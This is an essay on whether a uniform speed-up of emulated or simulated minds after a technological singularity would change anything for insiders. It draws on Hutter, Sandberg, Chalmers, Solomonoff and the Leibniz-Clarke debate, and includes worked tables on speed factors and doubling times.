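# Subjective and Objective Time in a Post-Singularity Speed-Up: Whether a Faster Pace Changes Anything for Those Who Live Through It

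## Subjective time, objective time and the argument from a uniform speed-up

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines take over the improvement of technology and progress becomes far faster than ever before. Writers use the word in several senses. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) reserves it for an infinite change of some observable quantity in finite time, and concedes that the laws of physics will probably rule that out. He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which minds become far more capable than human ones, from a speed explosion, in which computing power grows very rapidly. Here, a speed explosion means a rapid, self-reinforcing increase in computing speed, whether or not minds also become more capable.

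Brain emulation is one way for minds to take part in a speed explosion. An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain and running the result on a computer. The copy thinks faster on a faster computer. Suppose a society of such minds runs a thousand times faster than we do and gets through a century of history in about five weeks. This would look frantic to us, but it is less clear whether it would look frantic to anyone living there. Hutter asks whether an explosion can "actually be felt from the 'inside' if everything is sped up uniformly". He calls a mind within the accelerated society an insider and an unaccelerated human watching it an outsider.

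### Two clocks and a speed factor

Objective time is time as physical clocks and calendars measure it. An agent's subjective time is how long a present-day human would need for the same amount of thinking and experience. The speed factor *s* is subjective time divided by objective time. A present-day human has *s* = 1. An emulation that does forty subjective hours of thinking in 2.4 objective minutes has *s* = 1,000.

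| Objective time | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000 | Subjective time at *s* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| 1 month | 83 years | 83,000 years |

A subjective year takes a little under nine hours of objective time at *s* = 1,000 and about 31 seconds at *s* = 1,000,000. A subjective century takes 36.5 days at the lower speed and 53 minutes at the higher.

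Subjective time in this sense measures how much processing a mind does. It can differ from felt duration, which is how long an experience seems to last. A dull hour seems longer than an absorbing one, though both last an hour.

### The argument in steps

The case for saying that a faster pace makes no difference to insiders runs as follows.

1. An agent can tell how fast a process runs only by comparing it with another process, such as a clock, a heartbeat, a neighbour's work or its own train of thought.
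2. A uniform speed-up is an equal increase in the rate of all agents and of everything they interact with. It multiplies every process that an agent could use for comparison by the same factor.
3. The ratio between any two rates therefore stays as it was, and so does the order of events.
4. What agents experience, and what they can decide in time, depend only on the order of events and on relative rates.
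5. A uniform speed-up therefore changes neither what agents experience nor what they can decide.
6. Only the comparison with our present pace is left. No inhabitant of the faster society lives at that pace, so the comparison describes nobody's situation.

Step 3 rests on simple arithmetic. If events in the slow history happen at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃, the same events in the fast history happen at *t*₁/*s*, *t*₂/*s* and *t*₃/*s*. Dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the events and the ratio between any two intervals. If a letter takes two days to arrive and its reader takes one day to answer it, then at *s* = 1,000 the letter arrives in just under three minutes and the answer takes just under a minute and a half. The letter still takes twice as long as the answer, and on the subjective clock the two intervals are still two days and one day.

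The other steps can be disputed. Step 2 describes a hypothetical world, and a real future may not match it. Step 4 is an assumption about minds, and anyone who thinks consciousness depends on brain processes running at particular absolute rates will reject it. Hutter comes close to accepting it when he assumes that the human mind, like everything else in nature, is computable, since a computation has the same steps in the same order at any speed. Step 6 holds only if the society has no outsiders, or at least none whose situation matters.

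The argument also does not cover every case of "a century in five weeks", because it applies only when minds speed up as much as their surroundings. At *s* = 1,000, the five weeks contain a hundred subjective years, so insiders meet no more novelty in a subjective year than people met in an average year of the original century. At *s* = 100, the five weeks contain only ten subjective years, so insiders would experience ten times as much change per subjective year.

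An early version of the idea comes from a September 1998 mailing-list debate about Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularized the word "singularity". The economist Robin Hanson had read Vinge as claiming that progress gets faster as processors do. He objected that computers had become much faster over the century without much effect on the rate of progress. In *Re: Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1998), now known for his writing on the dangers of AI, replied that the processors of the time were not intelligent, and that their speed would matter once they were. He thought that, all else being equal, progress is proportional to processor speed, assuming either that problem-solving is the main bottleneck or that the tools that handle matter work on the same timescale as the minds. Speed is then "simply a matter of scale", and the only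 new thing is a subjective time that looks short, or even instantaneous, to a human observer.

Yudkowsky then sketched an entry for his notes called "Synchronization". If the singularity takes a thousand subjective years and everyone is synchronized, he wrote, "we might still have time enough for fun". He added in brackets that this was "very slightly plausible" and would require a global cooperative effort, so he plainly doubted that people would manage the synchronization. This was an aside in an email, and he did not work it out, but his two conditions are the ones a uniform speed-up needs. Tools that keep pace with thought correspond to "everything they interact with" in step 2, and synchronization corresponds to "all agents".

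Twenty years later, *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) reviewed the economics, risks and ethics of faster computation. Sandberg began with a uniform speed-up: "If everything speeded up equally, there would be no change." He explained that we notice time mostly through things changing relative to each other. "Speeding up" must therefore mean that more events of one kind occur relative to other events, or that an event now comes before another that it used to follow.

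His examples of the value of speed all fit this definition. A weather forecast that once took years of calculation becomes useful when a computer finishes it in hours, because the weather has not sped up. Rapid diagnosis helps a patient because the disease progresses no faster than before. Similarly, a steam engine's governor, the device that keeps the engine's speed steady, must react quickly enough to follow the engine. If it reacts too slowly, the engine's speed swings back and forth, and if the engine changes too fast, a governor that used to be adequate can lose control of it. Sandberg noted that nothing changes if the controller and thequantity it controls both speed up. Anyone who claims that a speed-up will have some effect therefore needs to identify what did not speed up.

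### Whether time has a rate of its own

An older dispute lies behind Sandberg's remark, over whether time passes at a rate of its own, apart from the things that change in it. Newton held in *The Principia* (1687) that absolute time flows uniformly "without reference to anything external", and that every motion can speed up or slow down but the flow of time cannot. Leibniz disagreed in his third letter (1716) to Samuel Clarke, the English theologian who defended Newton's side. He wrote that instants without things are nothing, and consist only in the order in which things succeed each other. If time were something more, God would have had to choose between creating the world when he did and creating the same world a year sooner, with no possible reason for either. Clarke replied with what amounts to a uniform speed-up. He wrote in *Dr. Clarke's Fourth Reply* that events may succeed each other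 "faster or slower in the same Order of Succession", so time must be more than the order. He had already argued that a real difference can go unnoticed: a man shut up in the cabin of a smoothly sailing ship cannot tell that it is moving, yet the motion is real and a sudden stop would have real effects. Leibniz, in *Mr. Leibniz's Fifth Paper*, denied that the same succession could take more or less time, because a longer time would contain more successive states and a shorter time fewer. Clarke's last reply, in the Newton Project's transcription, dismisses this as a contradiction, since it makes time both a mere order and a quantity lying between the things in that order. Philosophers now call Newton's position Platonism or substantivalism about time, and Leibniz's reductionism or relationism. One of the test cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time* is a world in which every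 physical process suddenly happens twice as fast.

The argument about the singularity holds whether Newton or Leibniz was right. A follower of Newton can say that the faster world really is in a different state and still agree that its inhabitants would notice nothing, just as the man in the cabin notices nothing. A follower of Leibniz can accept the speed factor because it compares real processes with one another and doesn't depend on an absolute flow of time. A faster computer is faster relative to the earth's rotation and atomic clocks, which stay as they were.

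### Three speed-ups that are easily confused

In the philosophers' case, every process in the universe would speed up, clocks included. Nobody could detect the change, because nothing would keep its old pace and serve as a standard. The speed factor would remain at 1, because the physical clocks that define objective time would run faster along with the minds.

Engineers could conceivably speed up agents together with a simulated environment. They would run the minds, their houses and their weather as one program and move it to a faster machine, as in the virtual society that Hutter describes. Everything inside the program would keep its relative speed, but the program would run faster as measured by a clock in the computer room. For insiders this speed-up is uniform as long as they interact only with things inside the program. The machine, its power supply and its owner are outside the program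 and keep their old rates.

An agents-only speed-up raises the rate of thought but leaves physical processes alone, so step 2 of the argument is false in this case. A cup that slides off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, which is nearly seven minutes for a mind at *s* = 1,000. Messages seem slower in the same proportion. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* calls this "subjective relativity": light has the same measured speed for everyone, but its subjective speed depends on how fast one thinks. Sandberg puts the speed of signals in optical fibre at about 70 per cent of the speed of light. At that speed, if someone in London sends a question to New York along a direct cable and it is answered immediately, the reply arrives after around 53 milliseconds. The sender waits 53 subjective seconds at *s* = 1,000 and almost fifteen subjective hours at *s* = 1,000,000.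 The signal's journey is a fixed wait, a step that takes the same objective time however fast minds run.

Sandberg adds two less obvious effects. A fast sensor receives less light or sound in each of its shorter sampling intervals, so random noise starts to drown the signal. Stronger signals or more broadly sensitive sensors help with this. A fast controller also has to wait through more steps of computation before motors and other moving parts respond. A mind with *s* = 1,000 and a human-sized body would spend most of its subjective time waiting for its limbs to move. Smaller, closer moving parts reduce the delay. Sandberg therefore expects fast computation to favour small systems in intense surroundings over large systems that depend on weak signals.

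The argument from a uniform speed-up therefore holds for a closed simulated world if its assumptions about minds are correct, but it does not support the claim that faster minds in the ordinary physical world would notice no change.

### Experience, decision and moral weight

"Does the faster pace change anything?" combines three questions that can have different answers, about what agents experience, what they can decide and how much their lives count. Suppose a trader stays at *s* = 1 while her competitors move to *s* = 1,000. Her day may feel exactly as it did before, but her competitors can now act on each piece of news before she has finished reading it. Her decisions have therefore lost most of their effect, even though her own speed hasn't changed.

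The six steps of the argument do not establish how much moral weight subjective time has, which requires a further premise. Suppose the owner of a simulated society with *s* = 1,000 considers leaving it paused for a weekend. Nobody inside would notice, since their clocks and thoughts would stop and resume together. If the machine ran instead, the inhabitants would live through about five and a half subjective years in those two days. The argument from the ratios and order of events shows that each of those years would be an ordinary year to them, but not whether the owner should count the weekend as two days of their lives or as five and a half years. That depends on whether what people are owed is measured by their own clocks or by the owner's.

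## A simulated world run faster as a whole

Hutter imagines a virtual world, like the online world Second Life, whose inhabitants are software copies of human minds. They trade, compete and invent things, and a computer in the real world simulates all of this. Suppose the computer's owner adds computing power and uses all of it to run the inhabitants and their surroundings faster by the same factor. Hutter concludes that the inhabitants could not notice the change, because their thoughts would speed up at the same rate as everything around them. This can be proved from how a simulation works, but the proof has a definite limit.

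### Why the inhabitants could not notice

A simulation advances in steps. At each step the computer holds a complete description of the virtual world, called its state, which covers every chair, clock and brain in it. The computer then applies a fixed rule to that state to get the next one. If *x*(*n*) is the state after *n* steps and *F* is the rule, then

*x*(*n*+1) = *F*(*x*(*n*))

This formula does not include the time the computer takes to compute a step. Suppose two machines start from the same state *x*(0), and one is a thousand times faster. Both compute *F*(*x*(0)), so both arrive at the same *x*(1). From there they both arrive at the same *x*(2), and so on for as many steps as they run.

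The inhabitants can't notice how fast the machine runs, because noticing is an event in a brain and their brains are part of the simulated state. Suppose an inhabitant puts the kettle on, looks at the kitchen clock when it boils and thinks that it took three minutes. The kettle, the clock and her thought all belong to states in the sequence. She could think "that was quick" on the faster machine only if some state differed from its counterpart on the slower one, and none does. The same goes for her memories and for any instrument she might build. Even if the owner changed the speed halfway through, she would still think that the kettle took three minutes.

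This is a proof about states, and a conclusion about experience needs a further assumption. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a man makes software Copies of himself and experiments on them, in one case by computing a Copy's mental states out of order. Egan explains in *The Dust Theory*, a later set of answers to readers, that he wanted to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of the states in time should not affect what the Copy experiences. He also agrees with readers who object that the experiments prove nothing, since the Copy's initial state determines its final state no matter how the computer does the calculation.

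An experiment on speed would have the same weakness. An inhabitant would describe her day in the same words after a slow run and a fast one, so we could not tell from her testimony whether the two days felt alike. Hutter is a functionalist, someone who identifies a mind by how it works rather than what it is made of, and would expect them to feel alike. Critics who tie consciousness to an absolute rate can accept the whole proof and still say that the fast run contained less experience, or none, but they then have to explain why the inhabitants would still describe their experiences as before.

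### More speed or more inhabitants

A faster run cannot save work by skipping states. Egan concedes that a computer almost certainly could not find a simulated brain's state ten seconds ahead without computing thousands of states in between. A subjective year therefore takes about the same number of operations at any speed, and the owner of a larger computer has to choose how to use it.

Suppose the computing power needed to run a virtual world is proportional to both the number of people in it and their speed. With ten times the computing power, the owner of a world of 1,000 people at *s* = 1 could run the same people at *s* = 10 or 10,000 people at *s* = 1. Either way, the computer would produce 10,000 years of individual life per calendar year. The original 1,000 people would not notice running faster. If the owner added 9,000 people instead, the original residents would notice their new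 neighbours at once and would probably see more inventions in each year of their lives.

Hutter points out that nobody in the larger world becomes more intelligent, since each person still has the same computing power. He does think a larger society can evolve faster, and that its intelligence might explode if one regards it as a single super-organism. But although ant colonies seem more intelligent than single ants, he doesn't find it obvious that intelligence keeps rising without limit as a group grows. He also sees no clear link between how many people take part in a decision and how good it is.

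If ten times as many people make ten times as many inventions, an outsider will count as many inventions per calendar year in a world with ten times the population as in a world run ten times faster. That count is therefore a poor guide to how fast life seems to change for the people in either world.

### Input from outside

The proof assumes that nothing enters the virtual world once it has started. If something does, the rule becomes

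*x*(*n*+1) = *F*(*x*(*n*), *u*(*n*))

where *u*(*n*) is whatever reaches the program from outside during step *n*. It could be a message, a picture from a camera or a reading of the clock in the computer room. Let the world take one step per unit of outside time at *s* = 1, so that it takes *s* steps in the same time when it runs faster. If input arrives at a rate *r* on the outside clock, each step receives *r*/*s* of it on average. A camera that sends 25 pictures per second gives an inhabitant at *s* = 1 a normal moving image. At *s* = 1,000 she waits 40 subjective seconds for each new picture. The inputs at a given step are no longer the same in the two runs, so the states can differ, and she can notice.

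This gives the exact condition for the argument. Two runs from the same initial state go through the same sequence of states if, and only if, at every step *n*

*F*(*x*(*n*), *u*ₛₗₒw(*n*)) = *F*(*x*(*n*), *u*fast(*n*))

where the two *u*'s are the inputs in the slow and the fast run. The simplest way to meet the condition is to seal the world, so that no input arrives at all. A recorded film also meets it if the computer plays the film in step with the program, and so does an outside partner who waits, like a chess opponent without a time limit. Researchers who train AI systems call an environment of this last kind "synchronous", a term that *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) explains: the environment stands still until the system acts. Output is harmless in itself. Outsiders can watch a sealed world as closely as they like, provided that nothing they do in response gets back in.

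Engineers have tried something close to this with an ordinary operating system instead of a virtual society. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) wanted to test software on networks faster than any they had. They ran the operating system in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a computer, and slowed the operating system's clock tenfold. Data arriving at one gigabit per second then appeared inside to arrive at ten. The change was easy to detect from within because the outside network still ran at its old rate.

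The team then slowed the network as well. When they slowed the machine tenfold, they cut the link's capacity from 100 megabits per second to 10 and raised its delay from 10 milliseconds to 100. When they slowed the machine a hundredfold, they cut the capacity to 1 megabit per second and raised the delay to 1 second. By the machine's own clock, the average gap between the data packets it sent was 0.458 milliseconds at normal speed, 0.451 when slowed tenfold and 0.448 when slowed a hundredfold. In another test the team also cut the machine's share of the processor tenfold, and the rate of data transfer again matched closely. The experiment tested software, not minds, but it supports the inference that scaling every part of a real system equally leaves its behaviour unchanged.

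It also shows what a small leak does. Some of the waiting, such as the time that data spent in the software managing the virtual machine, kept its old length. Let *R* be the delay of the network link before the team lengthened it, *δ* the part of the wait that nobody rescaled and *k* the slowing factor. With perfect scaling the machine would measure a wait of *R* + *δ*, and Gupta and colleagues give the error relative to that as

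(1 − 1/*k*) × *δ*/(*R* + *δ*)

With *k* = 10, *R* = 80 milliseconds and *δ* = 1 millisecond, the error is about 1 per cent. If *δ* is also 80 milliseconds, it rises to 45 per cent. A nearly uniform change of speed can therefore be nearly unnoticeable, depending on how much of what an agent deals with keeps its old pace.

### The view through a window

Hutter writes that inhabitants with a window on the real world would see it slow down, and the people in it would seem slower but not more stupid. At *s* = 1,000, an outsider's blink would last about three minutes and a ten-second sentence nearly three hours. The speaker's voice would drop about ten octaves, far below the range of human hearing, so a listener would have to record it and play it back faster. If the computer kept accelerating steeply enough, an endless subjective future would fit into a finite amount of outside time, and the view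 from the window would slow to a halt.

Egan's novel describes the same window from the slow side, since his Copies run seventeen times slower than flesh-and-blood people. The Copy of Paul Durham showers and eats breakfast in a simulated flat, and neither feels slow to him. Then a window opens on the real study, where the original Durham lets out a squeak, and a second window replays it as speech four octaves lower. Four octaves are a factor of sixteen, which is close to Egan's seventeen. Relatives who want to visit a Copy properly must slow their own minds to match, so an afternoon with great-grandfather takes half a week of ordinary time. Most exchange video recordings instead. The novel is only an illustration, but it shows that a difference in speed can separate people whose own days seem normal to them.

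In Hutter's account, outsiders can record events inside a faster world and study them in slow motion for a while, but they keep falling further behind. At *s* = 1,000, outsiders who spend a year watching the recording at a normal pace see one year of the inhabitants' history, while the inhabitants live through a thousand. Later the recording equipment can't keep up, and outsiders can measure only coarse statistical properties or the machine's heat. The inhabitants could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can take in only so much. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from random noise, so a society that compresses everything might look like noise from outside. He concludes that intelligent interaction between the two sides soon becomes impossible.

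Robin Hanson disagreed in *Hutter on Singularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He compared outsiders to foragers living beside farming societies and to farmers living beside industrial cities. In both cases, change was faster for the insiders and became harder to follow as it sped up, but there was no sharp boundary at which understanding became impossible. The comparison is somewhat too comforting, because foragers and farmers thought and spoke at the same speed. At *s* = 1,000, an inhabitant waits six weeks for a reply that takes an outsider an hour. Still, Hanson seems right that speed alone sets no sharp boundary. If intelligence has an upper limit and humans are not far below it, outsiders would be short of time rather than ability. Hutter himself allows that they could then understand a slow-motion recording for as long as their technology permits.

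### A faster agent or a faster environment

The ratio *r*/*s* also explains Hutter's more general comparison between an agent and its environment. Suppose an analyst receives 60 reports an hour and thinks about each for a minute. Doubling her thinking speed, the rate at which reports arrive, or both would each affect her differently.

| What runs twice as fast | Per hour of the analyst's own time | Effect on her decisions |
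|---|---|---|
| Analyst and environment | 60 reports, one minute each | None |
| Environment only | 120 reports, 30 seconds each | Better informed, less reasoned |
| Analyst only | 30 reports, two minutes each | Better reasoned, less informed |

If the environment speeds up, the effect on the analyst is the same as if she had slowed down. Hutter does not think this must make her decisions worse. He gives the example of someone held up by slow colleagues, who gets more done if the colleagues speed up. But the extra information helps only if the analyst has enough spare computing power to process it, and he suspects there is a limit to how much of it she could use. The benefit of extra thinking may also be limited, since there is only so much to work out from a given amount of information, though he finds this much less clear.

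The faster analyst is less informed only per hour of her own time. When the next report arrives, she has read every earlier one, just as she would have at normal speed, and has thought about each for twice as long. Hutter likewise lists more intelligent decisions as the result of speeding up the agent, measured by the environment's time. She is worse off only if her own clock sets her deadlines, so that she must decide before the reports arrive.

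An environment also sets deadlines, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument in *Fast Thinking* (1987) relies more on these than on the supply of information. Replying to John Searle, who held that running a program could never be enough to give a computer a mind, Dennett called speed "of the essence" for intelligence. He reasoned that a creature that cannot work out what is happening around it fast enough to fend for itself is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is. He added that only relative speed counts. In a universe where the important events unfolded a hundred times more slowly, an intelligence could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing, although it would be helpless at that speed in our universe.

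Dennett then imagined two machines running the same program, one of them about a million times slower and built from beer cans and string, as in Searle's example. Only the fast one could guide a body through the real world, so he thought we might call it literally a mind, but not the slow one. He denied that speed above some critical level has a mysterious effect of its own, and noted that slowing down the outside world, if that made sense, would work as well as speeding up the machine.

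In a sealed simulation, the events that the inhabitants must respond to are part of the program and slow down with them. By Dennett's reasoning, a slower computer would therefore not make them less intelligent in their own world, though they would be too slow to steer a robot in ours. Searle would reject Dennett's test, because he held that a machine could cope perfectly well with the world without being conscious. But even if Searle is right about consciousness, Dennett's point about the need to act in time still holds.

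*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 tasks in games and on simulated websites, such as winning an auction before the bidding closed. The game or website either paused while the model was thinking or kept running. At the same setting for reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks when it paused, but 14 and 24 per cent, respectively, when it kept running.

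Some of that loss could come from slow servers rather than long deliberation, so Tang and colleagues ran a third condition in which simulated time advanced by one second for every 64 tokens (the word fragments that models produce), whatever the speed of the servers. The two models then completed 30 and 34 per cent, still less than half their paused scores. More reasoning helped all six models in this comparison when the world was paused, but had mixed effects when it kept running. Speed alone was not enough either, since a model called Jev 1.13 answered in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8 per cent of tasks.

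An agent can also combine quick reactions with slower planning. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), a system that did this performed better than systems limited to one or the other as tasks became harder and time shorter.

### Power, failure and attack

Hutter calls his scenarios caricatures and expects a real virtual world to contain faster and slower minds side by side. Even a world sped up uniformly would run on a physical computer, and he notes that machines in real factories would have to build each new generation of hardware. The computer needs electricity, and it can break down or be attacked. Running it faster does not change the states the inhabitants pass through, but they reach more of them before something goes wrong. If the computer fails after an outside time *T*, they have had *sT* of subjective time.

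A hazard rate is the chance of a bad event per unit of time. Suppose the computer has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per calendar year, from floods and fires for example, so that it lasts ten calendar years on average. The inhabitants would notice nothing unusual about any single year, but on average they would get 10,000 years of life at *s* = 1,000, compared with ten at *s* = 1. The risk in each subjective year would fall from about 10 per cent to about 0.01 per cent.

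Hazards that come with use don't shrink in this way. A memory cell that wears out after a fixed number of writes lasts just as long on the inhabitants' clock at any speed. So does a fixed stock of fuel, if the energy per operation doesn't change with speed. A mains connection delivers limited energy per calendar hour, so it limits how fast the simulation can run.

Repairs also happen in outside time. If a fault slows the whole simulation evenly until a technician arrives the next day, nobody inside notices. But if the fault disables one virtual city while the rest keeps running at *s* = 1,000, the city is missing for 2.7 subjective years.

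An attack is different because the inhabitants might want to prevent it. If people outside need a month to prepare a raid on the computer building, inhabitants at *s* = 1,000 have 83 subjective years to plan a defence. To use that time, they need news of the raid and some means of acting outside, so their world can't be sealed. Any guards they call or doors they close outside will still move at ordinary speed.

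## Computers that design faster computers: one history on two clocks

In Hutter's virtual world, the computer's owner decides when to speed it up. Suppose instead that the minds inside design the next computer themselves. They are as capable as human engineers, run on the fastest machines available, and move to a faster machine as soon as they have one. Each improvement then reduces the outside time needed to make the next.

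The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out this argument for a speed explosion in *The Singularity*. He started from a version of Moore's law, the observation that computer speed doubles at regular intervals, and took the interval to be two years. He credited the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff and quoted a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996: "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work." Two years after machines reach human equivalence, their speed doubles. The next doubling takes one year, and the one after that six months.

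The argument depends on the word "subjective". Human engineers need two calendar years to do two years of work, however fast their computers are, but engineers who run on the computers need only one once the speed has doubled. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky's article is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the reasoning from hardware trends. But the arithmetic is still useful because it describes a history that reaches a singularity in calendar time and continues forever in subjective time.

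### The same doublings on two clocks

Let *S* be the speed of the current computers relative to the first ones that ran these minds at human speed. The engineers' speed factor is then also *S*, so two subjective years of work take 2/*S* objective years.

| Doubling | *S* during the work | Objective time for this doubling | Objective total | Subjective total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
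| 2nd | 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 years |
| 3rd | 4 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 6 years |
| 4th | 8 | 3 months | 3.75 years | 8 years |
| 10th | 512 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 20 years |
| 17th | 65,536 | 16 minutes | 4 years less 16 minutes | 34 years |

After *n* doublings the objective total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + ... = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This gets ever closer to four years without reaching it, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years.

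A second version lets speed grow continuously. Write *τ* for subjective time and *t* for objective time, both in years. Steady growth on the subjective clock and the definition of the speed factor give two equations:

d*S*/d*τ* = *kS* and d*τ* = *S* d*t*

A doubling every two subjective years makes *k* = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35. Combining the equations gives d*S*/d*t* = *kS*², and if *S* starts at 1 the solution is

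*S* = 1/(1 − *kt*)

Speed becomes infinite at *t* = 1/*k*, which is about 2.9 years. The subjective time that has gone by is

*τ* = −ln(1 − *kt*)/*k*

and this grows without bound as *t* approaches 1/*k*.

The two dates differ because the engineers change computers at different intervals. In the stepwise version, they work at the old speed until a machine twice as fast is ready. In the continuous version, they use every small gain immediately, so the first doubling takes 1.44 objective years instead of two, and every later doubling is shortened in the same proportion. If they moved to a new machine after each gain of 10 per cent, the date would fall at about 3.0 objective years. For the engineers, each doubling takes two subjective years in every version.

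In subjective time, the continuous solution is *S* = e^(*kτ*), which is ordinary exponential growth. On the engineers' calendar, computer speed doubles every two years and is finite at every date, so the singularity that outsiders would put at 2.9 or four years never occurs. Hutter described the same endless subjective future within a finite outside time for his virtual world. Like the inhabitants of that world, the engineers could notice the growth only by looking at something outside, such as a physical clock.

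### More researchers instead of faster ones

The model in Solomonoff's own paper is rather different. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) did not write about the speed of individual minds. His equations describe how many researchers there are and how much computing a dollar buys. Let *c* be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

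d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

By the first equation, money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper faster as more researchers work on it. Solomonoff chose *A* = ln 2 / 4 because the cost of computing was halving about every four years with human researchers alone. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*

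The squared term makes *c* infinite after a finite time for any positive rate of spending. At *R* = 1, where a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, *c* becomes infinite after 4.62 years. At *R* = 0.1 this takes 11.11 years, and at *R* = 0.01 it takes 21.51 years.

Solomonoff preferred the middle value. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost 100 billion dollars then and 100 million dollars forty years later. Spending ten million dollars a year from that point would lead to what he called the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He did not take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean the equations no longer hold, but he did expect a community at least a hundred times as productive by then. He compared the shock to receiving relativity,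 cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power and large computers within a single year.

As with the larger and the faster virtual world, outsiders could see the same history in both models while the researchers live through very different ones. In Solomonoff's equations, the cost of computing halves about every two weeks when *c* = 100. If there are a hundred times as many researchers thinking at *s* = 1, each of them lives through a halving every two weeks. If the same number of researchers as before think at *s* = 100, each halving takes about four subjective years, the interval human researchers were used to in 1985.

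### Physical limits on computing speed

Chalmers pointed out that relativity and quantum mechanics prevent any real computer from doubling in speed forever, and that a limited supply of energy would prevent it even in a universe without them. He still thought speed might reach its physical limits, and that human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

The most basic limit Sandberg reviewed comes from quantum mechanics. A system with mean energy *E* needs at least *πħ*/2*E* to change into a fully distinguishable state, where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2*π*. A computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could therefore perform at most about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, on some 10³¹ bits. Its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Ordinary matter fails long before that, because above about 10¹⁵ transitions per second the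 energy involved exceeds that of chemical bonds and the material starts to break up. Sandberg put the computers of 2018 a factor of about 100,000 below this limit.

Fast computers also have to be small. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a millionth of that time. Parts that have to exchange signals within one cycle can be no further apart than light travels in that cycle. Adding processors gets around this limit only if the work can be divided. A thousand processors can add a thousand numbers in about ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. They can't divide up the steps in calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity this way, because each step depends on the one before.

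Because better algorithms can save steps, a mind could think faster even after switching speed reached its limit. Sandberg cited an estimate that algorithms have often contributed half as much as hardware progress, or even as much. As a rough figure, though, suppose that the engineers begin at human speed on present hardware and can speed up by a factor of 131,072 (17 doublings).

The engineers reach the ceiling after 34 subjective years, or just under four years for outsiders. The last 20 of those subjective years fall within the final eleven and a half days of outside time. The doublings then stop, but the engineers go on living at the speed they have reached, 359 subjective years per outside day. A week later, the explosion still seems recent to an outsider, but the engineers have lived some 2,500 years without getting faster computers.

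If the ceiling on computer speed were 1,000 times higher, reaching it would take ten more doublings. These would last 20 subjective years but only about 16 objective minutes, so for outsiders the date would hardly change.

### A fixed wait in each generation

These calculations count only the thinking involved in developing a new computer and leave out the time needed to make the chips. A faster computer speeds up simulated tests of a new design, but a furnace takes just as long to heat silicon however fast the chip's designer thinks.

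Yudkowsky later raised a related doubt in the post *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he asked how much Moore's law would slow down if engineers at the chip-maker Intel could use only computers from 1998. He didn't work at Intel and could not give a figure, but he thought anyone who expected progress to fall to the rate of 1998 would be "way off base". His example concerns human engineers' tools, and the engineers think at the same speed whatever computers they use. But it does suggest that progress in chips depends on much besides computer speed.

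The simplest way to include manufacturing is to add a fixed wait *f* to each generation, which then takes 2/*S* + *f* objective years. After *n* doublings, the objective total is

4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *nf*

The first term still stays below four years, but the second grows without limit. Any finite period now contains only a finite number of doublings, so speed never becomes infinite. With *f* equal to one month, the doublings settle to about one a month.

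| *S* during the generation | Objective length of the generation | Subjective work | Subjective wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 months | 2 years | 1 month |
| 8 | 4 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 24 | 2 months | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1,024 | 1 month and 17 hours | 2 years | 85 years |
| 65,536 | 1 month and 16 minutes | 2 years | 5,461 years |

With the wait included, doublings speed up for outsiders, from one in 25 months to one a month. For the engineers they slow down, from one in just over two years to one in 87 years at *S* = 1,024 and one in more than 5,000 years at *S* = 65,536. Seventeen doublings take outsiders about five years and five months, 17 months longer than without the wait. They take the engineers nearly 11,000 years, compared with 34 years without it.

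This is the agents-only speed-up again. At *S* = 1 the month in the factory is a minor nuisance. The factory does not change afterwards, but the month comes to dominate the engineers' lives because the rest of their work gets faster.

They could skip the wait by pausing themselves whenever a design goes to the factory and resuming when the chips arrive. They would then again experience 34 years with a doubling every two years, although a month would pass outside during each pause. They could also keep several designs in production at once, or spend the 85 years on a better design, so that each new machine is far more than twice as fast as the last.

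### When growth can reach infinity in finite time

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, contains a general result that covers this last possibility. It concerns any process in which AI systems improve their successors in a series of steps. The time for one trip round the loop is the generation time, *T*ₙ for the *n*th trip, and *A*ₙ measures capability after that trip. Capability becomes infinite at a finite date, which the paper calls singular growth, if and only if two conditions hold:

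- The sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + ... is finite.
- *A*ₙ grows without bound as *n* increases.

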